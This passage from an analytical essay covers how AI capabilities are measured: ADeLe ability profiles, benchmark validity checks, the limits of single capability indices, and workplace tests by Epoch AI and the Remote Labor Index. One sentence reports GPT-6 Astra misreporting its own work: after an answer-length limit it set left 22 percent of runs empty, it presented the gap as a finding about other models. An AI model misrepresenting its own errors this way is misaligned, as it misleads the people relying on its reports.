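3. The researchers give the questions to the model they want to assess and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. A question rated 3 for logic counts on the logic scale only if none of its other ratings is above 3.
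4. The model's ability on each scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Its 18 abilities form its profile.
5. A separate program learns to predict, from a question's ratings, whether this model will get it right. It can then make a prediction for any new question that GPT-4o has rated.

Five people also rated a sample of questions, and GPT-4o agreed closely with their consensus.

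An ability defined this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions a benchmark includes. In a preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62 percent of the questions on its natural science curve correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Including every level-5 question 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

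Comparing a model's profile with the ratings can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has abilities of between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales, and its scores on four "reasoning" benchmarks vary enormously:

| Benchmark | Score | What the ratings show |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typical reasoning demands of only 0 to 2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Harder reasoning than GSM8K |
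| GPQA | 59.1% | Easier reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning demands around 4 and sometimes 5 |

#### Accuracy on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the program had given a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

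The program's average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not trained on, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks it had not trained on. Its predicted probabilities had average errors of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, respectively. A rival program that used the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on new ones, and it took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the first program.

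A benchmark average gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't predict which questions a model will answer correctly and is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would combine a single ability score for each model with a single difficulty rating for each question. The preprint reports similar accuracy with only six of the 18 scales, so the study doesn't show that prediction needs all of them.

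The prediction program uses decision trees, which split on thresholds such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. Its predictions therefore depend only on the order of the levels, so Lewis's objection that the steps on a scale may not be equal doesn't affect them. The objection does apply to the researchers' claim that the abilities they measure are true quantities.

The results show that a model's failures follow a pattern that carries over from one task to another. They don't show that the models' skills transferred, because the tasks were new to the prediction program but not necessarily to the 15 models, which may have trained on similar or identical questions. The pattern is still some evidence against the most extreme kind of bundle, in which a thousand programs have nothing in common. In such a bundle, knowing where the chess program fails would not help predict the mistakes of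 the program that reads X-rays.

The 15 models are also old, ranging from Babbage-002, which got 10 percent of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84 percent. The benchmarks contain few good questions at level 5 or above, so today's best models might get nearly everything right and leave little to predict. All the questions are text, and none requires a model to work for hours with a computer. The predictions might not be as accurate for GPT-6.2 Astra preparing a hospital's budget.

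#### What the benchmarks measured

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. For each ability that a benchmark claims to test, its questions should have an average demand of at least 2 and vary in difficulty, with a standard deviation of at least 1. Their average demand on every other scale should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both requirements.

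In an essay, the ADeLe Team gives each of 14 benchmarks a validity score. It takes all the abilities that a benchmark claims to test or actually tests, and calculates the percentage that fall into both groups. SciBench scored highest, at 40 percent, and nine benchmarks scored zero. MedCalcBench, for example, claims to test medical calculation, but it met the criteria on only one scale, finding relevant details in the information provided.

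These criteria are unfair to broad benchmarks. Suppose a test covers five subjects equally, and every question needs level-4 knowledge of one subject and none of the others. The average demand in each subject is 4/5, or 0.8, so the test fails in all five, even though it measures them well. This may partly explain why MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, met the criteria for only one of the five areas of knowledge it covers. The criticism doesn't apply to narrower benchmarks such as TimeQA, which is meant to test reasoning about time. The preprint found that TimeQA's questions covered only a narrow range of difficulty in that kind of reasoning.

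### The case against a single index

The ADeLe Team argues that a single number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a poor summary of a general-purpose model. The team objects that the index's scale depends on which models and benchmarks Epoch AI has included, and that a single number doesn't show why a model fails at a particular task. It also argues that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because that ability doesn't distinguish between them.

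The choice of tests can easily decide which of two closely matched models ranks first. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, describes three versions of the Artificial Analysis index published within about a week in 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 in the earliest. Artificial Analysis then added new tests and removed one that had become too easy, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days later it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53. The changes were sensible, partly because they gave more weight to hidden questions, but they removed a five-point lead even though neither model had changed.

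A model that leads overall can also be weaker in the area that matters to a buyer, such as software engineering for a software firm. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the version that uses only software engineering benchmarks.

Models can have jagged abilities even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, though the ADeLe Team calls these two claims inconsistent. If every model is better at algebra than at counting the cups in a photograph, all of them are jagged, yet a single factor could still account for nearly all the differences between them. The team's own point about abilities that all models lack explains how this can happen.

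Epoch's index is still useful for measuring how fast the field is improving. A hospital deciding which requests to hand over to a model would learn more from ADeLe, if someone had recently tested the model with it.

### Broad scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared its index with its employees' work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Anson Ho, who led the paper behind the index, tried to give some of his tasks to AI in February 2026. The models failed every task. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but Ho would rather have started again than fixed it.

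In a larger study that followed in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

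Work that meets 65 percent of a task's requirements still fails, since a manager would send it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its own simpler chart style, but the model still drew a cluttered chart.

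Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index. In October, GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two tied on staff tasks.

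The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, because a study of this kind has so few tasks. Suppose there were 11, as in October, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95 percent margin for the average gap would be

2.23 × 25 / √11 ≈ 17 points

so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 34. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right. That is reasonable for tracking what remains to be automated, but it makes the average lower than it would be for all of Epoch's work.

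Other tests of professional work rank the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in areas such as law, finance and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own comparisons, in which Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the Agents' Last Exam test and passed more than twice as often on a set of legal assignments.

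An index that rates the two models as equal may accurately reflect their average performance across many kinds of work, but a firm with only one kind of work needs to know which model suits that work.

Models may differ in abilities that most benchmarks hardly test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He reports that most user feedback was negative, although the leading models tied at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index when he compared them at similar settings. Users' comments are weak evidence, but a benchmark that states its tasks precisely would not reveal this fault. Epoch's tasks leave more to the model's judgement, which may be why Astra did worse on them.

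#### The Remote Labor Index

The clearest sign that broad progress carries over to real work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values the projects at $144,000 in total and says they include architecture, video, audio and web design. Human judges compare each AI submission with the professional's work, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they find the AI's version at least as good.

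When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By the middle of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3 percent for the new model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those two models had also tied on Epoch's index in October, at 169.

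Benchmark scores rose over the same year, so a forecaster who expected freelance work to improve with them would have been right. But better models don't account for all of the improvement in freelance work, because the Center for AI Safety also used better software around the models in its mid-2026 tests. Developers may also have trained their models on more work of this kind, in which case the improvement would carry over less to other kinds of work.

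Benchmark scores are a poor predictor of how quickly the rate of completed projects will rise. Suppose a client rejects any project that misses even one of its 20 requirements. A model that meets each requirement 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes 0.85²⁰, or about 4 percent, of its projects. At 97 percent it completes about 54 percent, so a 12-point gain on individual requirements raises the completion rate by about 50 points.

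The AA-Briefcase benchmark illustrates the low end of this curve. It gives models projects that would take people weeks, with thousands of emails, messages and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks.

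### Generations and close rivals

Broad scores predict performance much better across generations of models than within a single generation. The closest thing to a direct measurement is Zhu's result that a model's average on other tests accounted for 77 percent of the variation in scores on four work-like benchmarks, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.88.

If the relationship is a straight line with normally distributed errors, the probability that the model with the higher average is also better at the work is

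P = Φ(r × d / √[2(1 − r²)])

where r is the correlation, d is the gap between the two models' averages in standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With r = 0.88, the formula gives:

| Gap between the two averages | Chance that the higher-scoring model is better at the work |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 55% |

The first row is like comparing models from different generations, and the last is like comparing today's leading models, where the index predicts little better than chance. The success of the Remote Labor Index forecast is therefore compatible with the puzzling results for Fable 5.2 and Astra. These percentages probably overstate how well the index predicts performance on real jobs, since the four benchmarks came from the same leaderboard as the scores used to predict them.

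Epoch AI reports a similar link between its index and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But time horizons are also measured on a set of test tasks, and in August 2026 Epoch still considered it an open question how its index relates to real-world impact. It hoped that someone might eventually relate a point on the index to an amount of revenue.

A more direct study would test models released within a few months of one another on a random sample of one employer's tasks, then correlate the results with their index scores. Like Burnham's proposed test, it would need many models for a precise estimate.

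Even if the correlation were high, an employer could not use it to predict which tasks a model will get wrong. The Decoder notes that weaker models on AA-Briefcase missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick similarly says that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. ADeLe is designed to predict such failures one question at a time, but it has not yet been shown to do so for current models on work of this length.
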